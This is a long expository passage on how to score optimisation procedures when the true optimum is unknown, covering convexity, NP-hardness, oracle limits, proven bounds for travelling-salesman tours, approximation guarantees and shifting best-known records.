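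Even when an objective has a true zero, one must still decide how much of the world it should include, and the ratio depends on that choice. Demange and Paschos give an example from bin packing, where the goal is to fit items into as few bins as possible. Adding items that each fill a whole bin makes the problem no harder, because each goes into its own bin. But if a procedure used 12 bins where 10 would do, adding 90 such items raises its ratio score from 10/12 = 0.83 to 100/102 = 0.98. The differential ratio does not change, because the worst packing also grows by 90 bins.

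The same thing happens on the road if the trip begins with 900 km of motorway that every route shares. The driver then covers 1,010 km where 1,000 would have been enough, and the ratio score rises from 0.909 to 0.990. The extra 10 km is 10 per cent of the part where the driver had a choice, but 1 per cent of the whole journey. Someone checking the fuel bill needs to count the whole journey, while someone judging the search should leave the motorway out.

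## When the best possible value can be known

The ratio score, the differential ratio and regret all require the global optimum. In *The limit of artificial intelligence*, Marwala wrote that practical problems are non-convex, and that in such problems one can never tell whether a decision is the best possible. If so, an assessor could seldom score a real decision with these measures. Convexity provides a guarantee that is hard to replace, but other knowledge about a problem can also identify its optimum, and some convex problems are intractable.

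### Why a local optimum of a convex function is global

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A set of options is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members. In a convex minimisation problem, the objective is a convex function and the options form a convex set.

Suppose a convex function has a local minimum at a point A, where its value is 10, and that its value at some distant point B is 6. The function cannot rise above the straight line between these two points on its graph. The line's height is 9.96 one hundredth of the way from A to B, and 9.996 one thousandth of the way. Points arbitrarily close to A therefore have values below 10, which contradicts A being a local minimum, so no point like B can exist.

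Liberti (2008), in *Introduction to Global Optimization*, proves this result and explains why it matters in practice. An optimisation program has to check at every step whether it can stop, so the check must be quick. Almost all programs therefore check only whether the current point is the best in its neighbourhood. In a convex problem, this is enough to show that the point is the best overall, but in a non-convex problem a program can pass the check at a point that is only the best nearby.

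Liberti calls convexity the "true discriminant" between easy and hard problems. By his definition, a problem with separate options is non-convex even if all its formulas are linear, because the line segment between two options contains points that are not options. Choosing from a list of roads is therefore a non-convex problem. Taken literally, Marwala's restriction would rule out scoring the 110 km route, although anyone with the list can find the shortest road on it.

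### One non-convex function is enough

The strongest support for Marwala's claim is a theorem in *Beyond Convex?* (Kearfott and Kreinovich, 2005). The paper asks whether one can enlarge the class of convex functions and still minimise every member quickly. Its theorem is about *closed* classes. A class is closed if it contains all linear functions and if adding two members, multiplying a member by a positive number, or replacing a member's variables with linear expressions always gives another member. The convex functions form a closed class.

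Minimising the functions in a closed class over a box, where each variable has a lower and an upper limit, is NP-hard if the class contains a non-linear convex function and a non-convex function. No algorithm can do it quickly for every function in such a class unless P = NP.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is itself NP-hard. Given a list of positive whole numbers and a target, the question is whether some selection from the list adds up to exactly the target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 12. Give each number a variable between 0 and 1, where 1 means including the number and 0 means leaving it out, and minimise

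x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂) + x₃(1 − x₃) + (3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ − 12)²

Each of the first three terms is zero when its variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so they penalise including a fraction of a number. These terms are the non-convex part. The squared term is convex and is zero only when the included amounts add up to 12. No term is negative, so the total can reach zero only if some selection adds up to the target. Here 3 + 9 = 12, so the minimum is 0. With a target of 11, no selection works, so the minimum is above 0. A fast way to minimise all functions of this form would therefore also solve subset-sum quickly.

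Kearfott and Kreinovich show that any non-convex function can supply the penalty for fractions. The graph of such a function rises somewhere above the straight line between two of its points. Subtracting that line, and narrowing the interval if necessary, leaves a function that is zero at both ends and positive in between. A similar construction turns any non-linear convex function into one with a single lowest point, which can replace the square.

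Finding the minimum to within a fixed tolerance is just as hard. The class allows multiplication by any positive number, so one can scale up the function until its minimum is either 0 or more than three times the tolerance. An approximate answer is then enough to tell the two cases apart, which solves subset-sum.

The theorem does not imply that every non-convex function is hard to minimise. Kearfott and Kreinovich point out that we can extend the class of convex functions to include any non-convex function whose minimum we already know, and every function in the larger class is still easy to minimise. However, the larger class is no longer closed under addition, because the sum of two of its members may be a function whose minimum nobody has found.

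NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so a particular instance may be easy. Three numbers allow only eight selections, few enough to check by hand. If there are a thousand numbers and the target is their total, the answer is to include them all. Liberti notes that the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programmes, takes exponentially long in the worst case but is extremely efficient on most practical instances. If P and NP differ, no fast method will find the optimum of every non-convex instance, but this claim is much weaker than Marwala's "never".

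### What sampled values leave open

In the subset-sum construction, anyone can read the formula. Often, though, a search procedure has no formula and can only choose an option and obtain its value, perhaps from a simulation or an experiment. Computer scientists call the source of such values an *oracle*. According to Lakshmanan (2024), in *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model*, an algorithm with only an oracle cannot compute the minimum of a non-convex continuous function even approximately, however much time it has.

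Suppose an algorithm for functions on the interval from 0 to 1 queries 1,000 points, receives the value 0 each time, stops, and reports a minimum of 0. Another continuous function is also 0 at those points but drops to −1 in a narrow dip between two of them. Given this function, the algorithm would receive the same values and so report the same minimum, which would be wrong by 1. More queries would narrow the gaps but never eliminate them, and a dip can be arbitrarily deep however narrow the gap. Querying the slope as well would not help, because a function can be flat at every queried point and still dip elsewhere.

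The argument applies to an algorithm that has to work for every continuous function. For any single function, a trivial algorithm can print the correct minimum, but the sampled values do not determine which function produced them.

The difficulty in this example comes from what the user does not know about the function, not from its shape, since a function that is 0 everywhere is convex. If the user knew beforehand that the function was convex, three queries would be enough, because a convex function that is 0 at 0, ½ and 1 must be 0 everywhere in between. Knowing this helps because convexity constrains the whole function, including the points that nobody has sampled.

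In *Global optimization requires global information*, Baritompa and Stephens (1996) studied methods that lack such information but can run forever. They showed that a deterministic method must sample a *dense* set to find the global optimum value, meaning that its samples must eventually come arbitrarily close to every point. If the samples left a gap, the method would miss any dip inside it. Adding randomness does not remove the limitation, because for some functions the probability of success is arbitrarily small. One of their examples is simulated annealing as used in practice, a popular method that sometimes accepts a worse option to escape a local optimum.

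A grid that becomes finer and finer samples densely, and for a continuous function its lowest value approaches the true minimum. But the values alone never show how close it has come. Törn, in *Global Optimization*, concludes that any stopping rule must rely on additional information or assumptions, or be more or less a rule of thumb. For this reason, he calls the global optimisation problem unsolvable in general. In particular cases, though, the additional information may be available.

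### What a limit on the slope buys

Suppose we know that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a *Lipschitz constant* of 10, meaning that its value changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. If we divide the interval into 100 equal parts and sample the middle of each, every point is within 0.005 of a sample, so its value is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 below that sample's value. The lowest sampled value is therefore within 0.05 of the minimum. A dip from 0 to −1 and back could not fit between neighbouring samples, which are 0.01 apart, because the function would need a distance of at least 0.1 to fall that far and another 0.1 to climb back.

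If the lowest sampled value is 2.00, the minimum lies between 1.95 and 2.00. A procedure that achieved 2.50 on the same function then has a ratio score between 0.78 and 0.80, whether or not the function is convex.

Using this knowledge takes far more computation when there are many variables. With ten variables, each between 0 and 1, and the same limit on the slope (measuring distance by the variable that changes most), a grid of the same fineness has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ points. Evaluating them at a billion samples per second would take more than 3,000 years. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) note in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* that no method can do substantially better than a grid for the worst functions.

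Many functions need far fewer samples, because a high value can rule out a wide area. If the lowest value so far is 2 and the next sample has a value of 4, the function cannot be below 2 anywhere within 0.2 of that sample. If that sample's value is 2 instead, it rules out values below 1.95 only within 0.005 of it. A method that chooses each sample based on earlier ones can therefore skip most of a function that is high nearly everywhere, but has to search a flat function closely.

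The first sample of a constant function is already optimal, but proving this is much harder. Bachoc and colleagues point out that it essentially takes a full grid of samples to rule out a hidden bump. *Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations* reports that when a function rises quickly around its global minimum, a well-designed algorithm can find a nearly optimal point with many fewer queries than worst-case theory predicts.

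Somebody still has to supply the limit on the slope. Bachoc and colleagues say that the exact limit, called the Lipschitz constant, is rarely known in practice, but that any larger number is also valid. However, doubling the limit doubles the size of the grid for one variable and multiplies it by 1,024 for ten. If the assumed limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The effort can be worthwhile when safety is at stake. Their example is a computer model in nuclear engineering whose output rises with the hazard, so a safety authority may want a guaranteed upper limit on that output.

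Knowledge other than a limit on the slope can also be useful. Törn and Lakshmanan both consider the region from which downhill steps lead to the global minimum. If this region is an interval at least 0.1 wide, a procedure is certain to find the minimum if it starts descents from points 0.1 apart, runs each one to the bottom and keeps the best result.

A formula can also settle the question. One of Lakshmanan's test problems is the Beale function, a standard non-convex example with two variables:

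(1.5 − x + xy)² + (2.25 − x + xy²)² + (2.625 − x + xy³)²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, and all three squares are zero at x = 3 and y = 0.5, so the minimum is 0. An algorithm that receives only values could not establish this. But an assessor who has the formula can still score that algorithm, because only the assessor needs the optimum. (The ratio score is no use when the best value is 0, but regret is simply the value achieved.)

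### Solved non-convex problems and intractable convex ones

Liberti gives the example of minimising x/4 + sin x for x between −3 and 6. This function has two local minima, about −1.42 near x = −1.82 and about 0.15 near x = 4.46. He uses it to illustrate a general method that divides the range into parts and finds a lower bound for the function in each, but for this function a short argument shows that the first minimum is the global one. The sine is never below −1, so the function is never below x/4 − 1, which is above −1.42 whenever x is greater than −1.68. Between −3 and −1.68 the function is convex, so its local minimum there is the lowest value in that part.

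Some large families of non-convex problems have fast algorithms that always find the optimum. One such family is finding the shortest route on a road map. Suppose a driver starts in a town with two roads out, a 30 km road to Ashby and a 50 km road to Corby, and a 10 km road joins Ashby to Corby. The shortest route to Ashby must be the 30 km road, because any other route would begin with the 50 km road and no road has a negative length. Corby is then 30 + 10 = 40 km away through Ashby, which is shorter than the direct road. Dijkstra's algorithm repeats this reasoning, each time fixing the distance to the nearest remaining town. Once it has fixed the distance to the destination, it has also proved that no shorter route exists.

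Another such family is finding the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix, which statisticians do to find the direction in which data points are most spread out. A simple instance is to maximise 3x² + y² over the circle x² + y² = 1. The circle is not a convex set, because the segment between two of its points passes through the inside. But 3x² + y² is never more than 3x² + 3y² = 3, and it equals 3 at x = 1 and y = 0, so the maximum is 3. The same argument works for any symmetric matrix after a rotation of the axes, and standard software computes the answer to high precision.

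There are also convex problems that no fast algorithm can solve unless P = NP. Take the museum with 100 junctions again, where the task is to find the size of the largest independent set. Give each junction a weight of zero or more. Let T be the total of the weights. Let S be the sum of their squares, plus twice the product of the two weights at the ends of each corridor. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that the size of the largest independent set is the smallest number t for which

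t × S ≥ T² for every choice of weights

One half of this is easy to check. If an independent set has k junctions, we can give each of them a weight of 1 and every other junction a weight of 0. No corridor joins two junctions in the set, so S = k and T² = k², which means t must be at least k.

The problem has a single unknown, t, and the objective is t itself. If one value of t meets the condition, so does every larger value, so the allowed values form a convex set and there is only one local optimum. Yet finding it is NP-hard, because it gives the size of the largest independent set. The hard part is checking whether a given t meets the condition for every choice of weights. This is an example of *copositive programming*, and *A nasty cone with nice properties* (Bomze, 2013) discusses how to express NP-hard problems in this form. This is consistent with Kearfott and Kreinovich's description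 of convex functions as easy to minimise, because they minimise over a box, where checking whether a point is allowed is trivial.

Whether a problem is convex can depend on how we write it. The function x − x² is not convex for x between 0 and 1, and its lowest value there is 0, at x = 0 and x = 1. If we treat x² as a second variable, y, the objective becomes x − y, which is linear, and the options lie on the curve y = x². Adding the area between this curve and the straight line that joins its ends makes the allowed set convex. The lowest value of x − y is still 0, because each added point lies on a straight line between two points of the curve, and a linear objective cannot be lower there than at both of those points.

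If only convex problems had a measurable score, the score of a procedure that returned x = 0 would be measurable in one notation and subjective in the other. A very wide range of non-convex problems can be rewritten as convex ones, but this does not make them easy to solve, because with many variables the filled-in set is often very hard to describe. Burer (2008), in *On the copositive representation of binary and continuous nonconvex quadratic programs*, rewrites non-convex quadratic problems with any mix of continuous and yes-or-no variables in this way, and Dür and Rendl (2021), in *Conic optimization*, survey the connections between such problems and copositive programming.

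### The highest prime and the missing optimum

Marwala's comparison of an unknown optimum to the highest prime number would suit a problem that has no optimum, since there is no highest prime. For example, for x of 1 or more, the function 1/x keeps falling towards 0 but never reaches it, so it has no lowest value. This function is convex, so the comparison fits some convex problems better than the non-convex ones that Marwala had in mind.

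A theorem of Weierstrass rules this out for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. The proof Liberti gives starts from the greatest number that none of the function's values goes below, and takes a sequence of points whose values approach it. Because the set is bounded, some of these points form a sequence that converges to a limit. The limit belongs to the set because the set is closed, and the function's value there equals that number because the function is continuous. The proof does not require convexity. It also gives no practical way to find the point, so an optimum can exist without anyone knowing it.

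A closer comparison from number theory is the first prime above some trillion-digit number. Euclid's proof guarantees that this prime exists, so it has a definite value even if nobody has computed it.

Liberti describes an optimisation problem whose best value remained unproven for centuries. The problem is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Isaac Newton said 12, and his contemporary David Gregory said 13. Liberti credits J. Leech with proving, more than 250 years later, that the answer is 12. The problem is non-convex when written as an optimisation over the positions of the balls.

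Suppose that in the meantime somebody had arranged 12 balls around a thirteenth. Newton would have given the arrangement a ratio score of 12/12 = 1 and Gregory a score of 12/13 ≈ 0.92, and nobody could have shown which of them was right. But Gregory's score would have been wrong even before Leech's proof, which did not change the arrangement or anyone's preferences.

In the case of the oracle, Marwala is right that an assessor without the optimum cannot calculate the exact score, but that makes the score unknown rather than subjective. The case looks more favourable to Marwala because no number of samples can settle whether the function has a hidden dip, and two assessors who have seen only a thousand zeros may reasonably disagree about how likely one is. The function still either has a dip or does not, and someone with its formula or a limit on its slope may be able to show which.

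## Scoring a procedure when the optimum is unknown

The shortest road between two towns is easy to find, so an assessor can score a driver's route exactly. Suppose instead that the driver's 110 km route is a delivery round with several hundred stops. Finding the shortest round is a travelling-salesman problem, and nobody has proved how short this one could be, so the assessor cannot calculate the exact ratio score. The most secure substitute for the unknown optimum is a pair of proven limits, one upper and one lower. A proven guarantee about the procedure in general is just as rigorous but less informative about this particular round. Other substitutes, such as the best round anyone has found, can mislead.

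### Two limits on the score

Suppose someone has proved that no round is shorter than 96 km, and another procedure has found a round of 102 km. The shortest round is then between 96 and 102 km, so the 110 km round scores between 96/110 = 0.873 and 102/110 = 0.927. Its regret is between 8 and 14 km.

The 96 km figure is a *bound*, a proven limit that the global optimum cannot beat. It is a lower bound because a shorter round is better; maximising profit would require an upper bound. Without a bound, an assessor could not rule out that the best round is half as long as the driver's. The 102 km round shows that the driver could have done better, which lowers the upper limit on the score. If nobody had found it, that limit would be 1.

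The interval puts limits on the score without using the global optimum, which Marwala thought impossible. Any two assessors who know the same bound and the same rival round will calculate the same interval. Comparing two procedures on one instance doesn't require the optimum either, because it cancels when one score is divided by the other. The score of the 110 km round is 102/110 = 0.927 times the score of the 102 km round.

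Specialists often report the *optimality gap*, which is the difference between the best value found and the bound, divided by the bound. Here it is 6/96, or 6.25 per cent. A large gap alone does not show whether the round is poor or the bound is weak.

### How to prove a lower bound

A bound usually comes from a *relaxation*, a version of the problem that drops some of the rules an option must obey. Every option allowed in the original problem is still allowed, so the best value can only improve or stay the same. In a minimisation problem, the relaxed optimum is therefore a lower bound on the original optimum.

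Suppose six villages lie in two groups of three. Villages in the same group are 10 km apart. The two shortest roads between the groups are each 40 km long and have no village in common. In any round trip, two links meet at each village. If we keep only this rule, the shortest solution is a separate triangle in each group, totalling 60 km. This is a valid lower bound, but a weak one, because two separate triangles are not a round trip.

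A real round must also cross between the groups at least twice. Of its six links, at least two are therefore 40 km or more, and the others are at least 10 km, so the total is at least 120 km. The driver can achieve 120 km by visiting all three villages in one group, crossing, visiting the other three and crossing back. This equals the lower bound, so no round can be shorter.

*Duality* turns this kind of argument into a list of charges, one for each link. Here, a link's charge is 5 km for each village at its ends, plus 30 km if it joins the two groups. That makes 10 km for links within a group and 40 km for links between the groups, so no charge exceeds its link's length. Every round includes the 5 km charge twelve times and the 30 km charge at least twice, so its length is at least 60 + 60 = 120 km. Anyone can check this by addition, without trusting the program that proposed the charges.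 Poorly chosen charges still give a valid bound as long as none exceeds the length of its link. With 4 km per village instead of 5, the bound is 108 km.

University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains that solving large instances also starts from the two rules in this example. A linear programme gives each link a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link. The numbers at each stop must add up to 2, and those on the links leaving any group of stops must add up to at least 2. Since the numbers can be fractions, the solution may include half-used links and be shorter than any real tour. The *cutting-plane method* then adds rules that every real tour satisfies, which raises the bound.

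A long-standing conjecture says that the shortest tour is never more than 4/3 of the bound from these two rules, provided that a detour through a third city never shortens a journey. Cook, Hougardy and Petrich (2026), in *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP*, confirmed earlier calculations that support the conjecture for up to 10 cities, and found that the published lists of cases to check for 11 and 12 cities were incomplete.

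*Branch and bound* raises the lower bound by splitting the problem. Suppose the relaxation for the delivery round gives 96 km and half-uses a bridge. Every real round either crosses the bridge or avoids it. If requiring the bridge raises the bound to 99 km and forbidding it raises the bound to 103 km, then no round that avoids the bridge can beat the 102 km round, and the program can discard all of those rounds without examining any of them. Every round must therefore be at least 99 km long, so the score of the driver's round is between 99/110 = 0.900 and 102/110 = 0.927. The program keeps splitting the remaining rounds until no group has a bound below the length of the best round found, which proves that round optimal.

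### The largest proven tours

In *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954) were the first to solve a large travelling-salesman problem with linear programming, proving that their tour of 49 American cities was the shortest. A group around William Cook at the University of Waterloo has solved the largest instances since then.

The group's largest tour proven optimal visits 119,614 stars, though University of Waterloo's *hyg119614* notes that the instance splits into two. The catalogue lacks distances for 10,215 of the stars and places them on a remote sphere around the Earth. The other 109,399 form a separate instance, which took 10 days to solve on a network of processors. Size is a poor guide to difficulty here, since according to University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*, the shortest tour of 49,687 British pubs was much harder to prove optimal,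 taking roughly 250 years of processor time.

The largest solved instance that uses road travel is a tour of 81,998 South Korean bars. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading program for finding good tours, received the data in December 2024. He found a tour of length 15,399,990 within an hour and one of length 15,386,177 a day later. The Waterloo group then spent about three months and an estimated 44 years of processor time proving that no tour is shorter than the second one. The one-hour tour therefore scores 0.9991, but nobody could be sure of that score until the proof was complete.

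For still larger instances, the group reports a tour and a bound:

| Stars | Best tour (parsecs) | Proven lower bound (parsecs) | Ratio score of the tour, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 979,419.1 | 979,414.9 | 0.999995 |
| 10,000,000 | 13,020,706.2 | 13,020,337.6 | 0.99997 |
| 1,331,906,450 | 4,961,937,077 | 4,943,597,110 | 0.9963 |

University of Waterloo's *250,000 Stars* reports that linear programming alone left a gap of 5.1 parsecs, which branch and bound reduced to 4.2. The gap for 1.33 billion stars is much wider, but that doesn't imply a worse tour. University of Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* attributes the wide gap to a weak bound and describes the tour as likely to be much better than the gap indicates.

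Bounds at this scale are possible because imperfect charges are still valid. For another set of stars, the linear programme had about 1.8 billion variables, and the University of Waterloo team solved it only approximately. The team reports that it then used the resulting charges to calculate a lower bound in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors could not invalidate the bound.

### Guarantees proved in advance

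An assessor who has no bound for an instance may still know which procedure produced the answer. An *approximation algorithm* is a fast procedure with a proof that its ratio score is at least a certain value on every instance. For example, the museum algorithm for vertex cover, which places guards at both ends of each corridor it picks, has a guaranteed score of at least 0.5.

The guarantee depends on the algorithm picking only corridors that have no guard yet, so that no two chosen corridors share a junction. If it picks *m* corridors, it places 2*m* guards, and any cover needs at least *m*, because no guard can watch two of those corridors.

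The proof compares the algorithm's answer with a lower bound, *m*, that the algorithm produces along the way, so it doesn't need to identify the smallest cover. The same bound can help score other procedures. If the algorithm picks 30 corridors, it places 60 guards and scores at least 30/60 = 0.5. A rival procedure that finds a cover of 52 guards scores at least 30/52 = 0.577. If the smallest cover has 50 guards, the true scores are 0.833 for the algorithm and 0.962 for its rival. Both limits are valid but pessimistic, which is usual for limits that must hold for the worst instance.

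Some guarantees come from comparing an answer with the solution to an easier version of the problem, called a relaxation. The Max-Cut problem is to split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Michel Goemans and David Williamson's 1995 algorithm first solves a relaxation in which each vertex gets an arrow from the centre of a many-dimensional sphere to its surface. An edge whose two arrows form an angle θ counts as (1 − cos θ)/2 of an edge, so it counts fully if the arrows point in opposite directions. The algorithm then splits the arrows with a random plane through the centre, which separates the two ends of that edge with probability θ/180°.

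At an angle of 134°, the relaxation counts 0.847 of an edge and the plane separates its ends with probability 0.744. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.878, the lowest ratio for any angle. The expected number of edges in the algorithm's cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the relaxed optimum. Since the relaxed optimum is at least as large as the best real cut, the expected ratio score is also at least 0.878.

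### What no fast algorithm can guarantee

Hardness-of-approximation results show that, under some assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than a certain score. For years, these limits were well above what known algorithms achieved. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) lists the best results that assumed only P ≠ NP. Those results ruled out guarantees above 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 for vertex cover and above 16/17 ≈ 0.941 for Max-Cut, so algorithms better than the two just described remained conceivable.

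The *unique games conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implied that both algorithms were already the best possible. In a unique game, each vertex of a graph gets one of several colours, and each edge has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell games where some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from games where every colouring satisfies hardly any.

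*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a proof of the unique games conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version verified by the proof checker Lean. Therefore, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a score above 0.5 for vertex cover or 0.878 for Max-Cut, apart from improvements that vanish as instances grow. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who noted that OpenAI also proved the Max-Cut limit directly, without relying on unique games.

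A month earlier, Karthik C.S. and Minzer (2026) had settled a related problem without assuming the conjecture, in *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover*. If each corridor in the museum joined *k* junctions instead of two, placing guards at all *k* ends of each picked corridor would guarantee a score of 1/*k*. They proved that when *k* is at least 4, no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher fixed score unless P = NP. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro found the proofs, and the two researchers then rewrote them.

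Their paper also limits what much slower algorithms can guarantee, but that result assumes the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which has since been refuted. The hypothesis states that the time needed to decide whether a list of three-variable conditions can be satisfied grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day with a refutation that Lean has also checked. Limits derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they need new proofs.

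The refutation of ETH makes no difference to anyone scoring a practical search. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation also does not imply that P = NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, so it leaves the limits for vertex cover and Max-Cut unchanged.

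These limits apply to guarantees over all instances, so they do not limit the score on a single instance. The travelling-salesman problem with arbitrary distances allows no useful guarantee unless P = NP, yet Helsgaun's program found the best tour of the Korean bars within days. For judging a single answer, a bound on that instance is nearly always more informative than a guarantee over all instances.

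### The best value anyone has found

When nobody has computed a bound, people often score the procedure against the best known value instead. In the delivery example, this gives 102/110 = 0.927, the upper limit of the interval. The optimum is at least as good as the best known value, so any error in the score favours the procedure. A procedure that holds the record automatically scores 1. If someone later finds a round of 98 km, the score of the 110 km round falls to 98/110 = 0.891, although the round itself has not changed, and the proven lower limit of 0.873 still holds.

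Best known solutions can improve quickly. CVRPLib, an online library of problems in which a fleet of vehicles must serve a set of customers, logs every improvement to them. For an instance called XTW-n876, in which customers accept deliveries only at certain times, CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) lists a new best distance of 84,358 on 4 November 2026. After many more improvements, the best distance on 25 November was 82,356, with the same number of vehicles. A procedure that returned the first solution would have scored 1 on 4 November and 0.976 on 25 November.

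AI has contributed to this turnover. On 16 November, Irfan Mahmutogullari improved six CVRPLib records using a method listed in the log as "AI-assisted local re-optimization", starting from the previous best solutions. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found new best values for a range of mathematical problems, but weeks later researchers using a conventional optimisation package beat four of them, according to CVRPLib.

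A record that has stood for years isn't necessarily optimal either. In August 2025, the library's organisers announced that 61 instances in a popular set of 100 had proven optima, that most of the other 39 records were likely optimal too, and that the last improvement dated from June 2021. On 22 November 2026, Yuchen Shi of Tongji University improved the record for one of the 39, X-n766-k71, twice, the second time by a single unit of distance.

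On a single instance, a new record lowers every procedure's score in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. When scores are averaged over several instances, a new record can change the order. Suppose procedure A finds routes of 100 and 111 km on two instances, procedure B finds routes of 110 and 100 km, and the record for each instance is 100 km. B has the higher average score, 0.955 to A's 0.950. If the record for the second instance falls to 85 km, A has the higher average, 0.883 to B's 0.880, although neither procedure has run again.

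The assessor also has to check what counts as a record. In CVRPLib, a solution with fewer vehicles counts as an improvement even if its total distance is longer. For the instance XTW-n895, the best solution on 11 November used 22 vehicles and covered a distance of 50,342. The best solution on 24 November used 21 vehicles and covered 53,126. Dividing the new distance by the old one would give the superseded solution a score of 1.06.

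### Exhaustive search of a smaller problem

An assessor can sometimes shrink a problem until a computer can check every option. Talami, Wright and Howard (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness, reliability and efficiency of a multi-objective sequential optimization approach*, did this for an office building design problem in which the aim was to reduce both heating demand and uncomfortable hours. They limited 11 building features to a few settings each and simulated every combination, up to 4,147,200 designs. The complete results showed which designs offered the best trade-offs between the two aims.

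They used this benchmark to score search procedures that examine only some of the designs. A method that chose the building's shape and fabric first, then its heating system and controls, found all the best trade-offs in 100,700 simulations. NSGA-II, a widely used method that breeds new designs from the better ones found so far, found 73.5 per cent of them in the same number.

These scores are exact for the researchers' list of designs, but a real architect has other options. Suppose the list allows 100, 200 or 300 mm of insulation, and 200 mm is the best of these. If 170 mm would be better still, a procedure that can choose any thickness may score above 1. A procedure that does well on a short list may also do badly on a long one. Talami and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their tests with lists of different lengths, the shortest with 874 designs. Unlike a ratio score, the 73.5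 per cent doesn't show whether the trade-offs that NSGA-II missed were much better than those it found.

### Agreement between repeated runs

A procedure that makes some of its choices at random may give different answers on different runs. When independent runs all end at the same value, people often take that value to be the optimum. This was correct for the Korean bars, where three independent runs had found tours of length 15,386,177 by 14 December 2024, and the proof that this was the optimum came two months later. Cook's group had seen similar agreement on a Japanese instance and was already confident before the proof that the Korean tour was at least very close to the best.

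Agreement between runs shows that the procedure is unlikely to find anything better, but a shorter round may still exist. Suppose each run has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the shortest round and otherwise ends at the same 102 km round. The probability that every run returns 102 km is then 0.99³ = 0.97 for three runs and 0.74 for thirty. If the chance per run were 10 per cent, the probability for thirty runs would be only 0.04. Thirty identical results are therefore good evidence against a better round that the procedure finds fairly often, but not against one that it rarely or never finds.

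Some statistical methods estimate the optimum from runs that return different results. They fit a distribution with a lowest possible value to the results and take that value as the estimate. Suppose a procedure's runs return rounds of 106 to 112 km, and the fitted minimum is 105 km. The 110 km round would then score 105/110 = 0.955. But the procedure may never build rounds that use a particular ferry, and then its results carry no information about how short those rounds are. The estimate here is too high, because another procedure found the 102 km round.

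One can also estimate the optimum without running the procedure. In *The application of machine learning models to optimal TSP tour length estimation*, Kou, Golden and Bertazzi use regression, random forests and neural networks to predict the length of the shortest tour. Any prediction error carries over to the score. If the shortest tour is 100 km and the model predicts 103 km, a 110 km tour scores 0.936 instead of 0.909, and an optimal tour scores 1.03 instead of 1. A 3 per cent error may be acceptable for judging a rough plan, but it would hide the differences between the best tour programs, which come within a small fraction of a per cent of the optimum.

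### Reporting the interval, its source and its date

For the 110 km round, a full report might read, "ratio score 0.873 to 0.927; lower limit from a linear-programming bound of 96 km, upper limit from a 102 km round found by another procedure; 5 December 2026". It should also name the program that produced each number, so that others can check them. Later work may narrow the interval by raising the bound or finding a shorter round, but if both limits were correct on that date, the true score will always lie between them.

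A score based on an estimated optimum needs a different label from one based on a known optimum, because the true score may be far from it. The report should give the estimation method and its typical error on instances with known optima.

Sometimes only one limit on a score is available. The University of Waterloo's *DAN59296* gives the date and length of each record tour for a 59,296-city instance, from 165,450 in February 2003 to 165,371 in October 2012, so the 2003 tour has a ratio score of at most 0.9995. The log gives no lower bound on the optimal length, and therefore no lower limit on the score.

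## Counting the cost of the search itself

All the scores so far depend only on the value a procedure achieved. A driver who finds the shortest route by tossing coins gets full marks, and so does a program that finds it a day after the parcel was due. Nobody should rely on either procedure, because the driver is unlikely to do so well again and the program's answer comes too late to use.

Averaging over trips corrects for luck. If a driver picks at random among three routes of 100, 110 and 200 km, one trip in three scores 1, but the average length is 136.7 km, which gives a score of only 100/136.7, or 0.73. The average depends on which trips the assessor includes. Lateness is harder to correct for, because the assessor has to work out what a better procedure could have achieved with the same time and computing power.

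### From the best action to the best program

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four standards of rationality for machines. The strictest, *perfect rationality*, requires an agent to take, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed so far. Working out that action takes time, and the world changes in the meantime, so no real agent meets this standard except in trivial environments.

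*Calculative rationality* requires only that the agent eventually returns the choice that would have been best when it started to deliberate. The program that finds the best route for a parcel a day too late is therefore calculatively rational. So is a chess program that follows every line of play to the end, though Russell and Subramanian note that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

*Metalevel rationality* covers the choice of calculations as well as the choice of action. The statistician I. J. Good called it *type II rationality* and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II rational chess player with a time limit for each move runs the sequence of calculations that leads to the best move, out of all those that finish in time. But finding that sequence is also a calculation, often a harder one than choosing the move, and the definition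 leaves out the time it takes.

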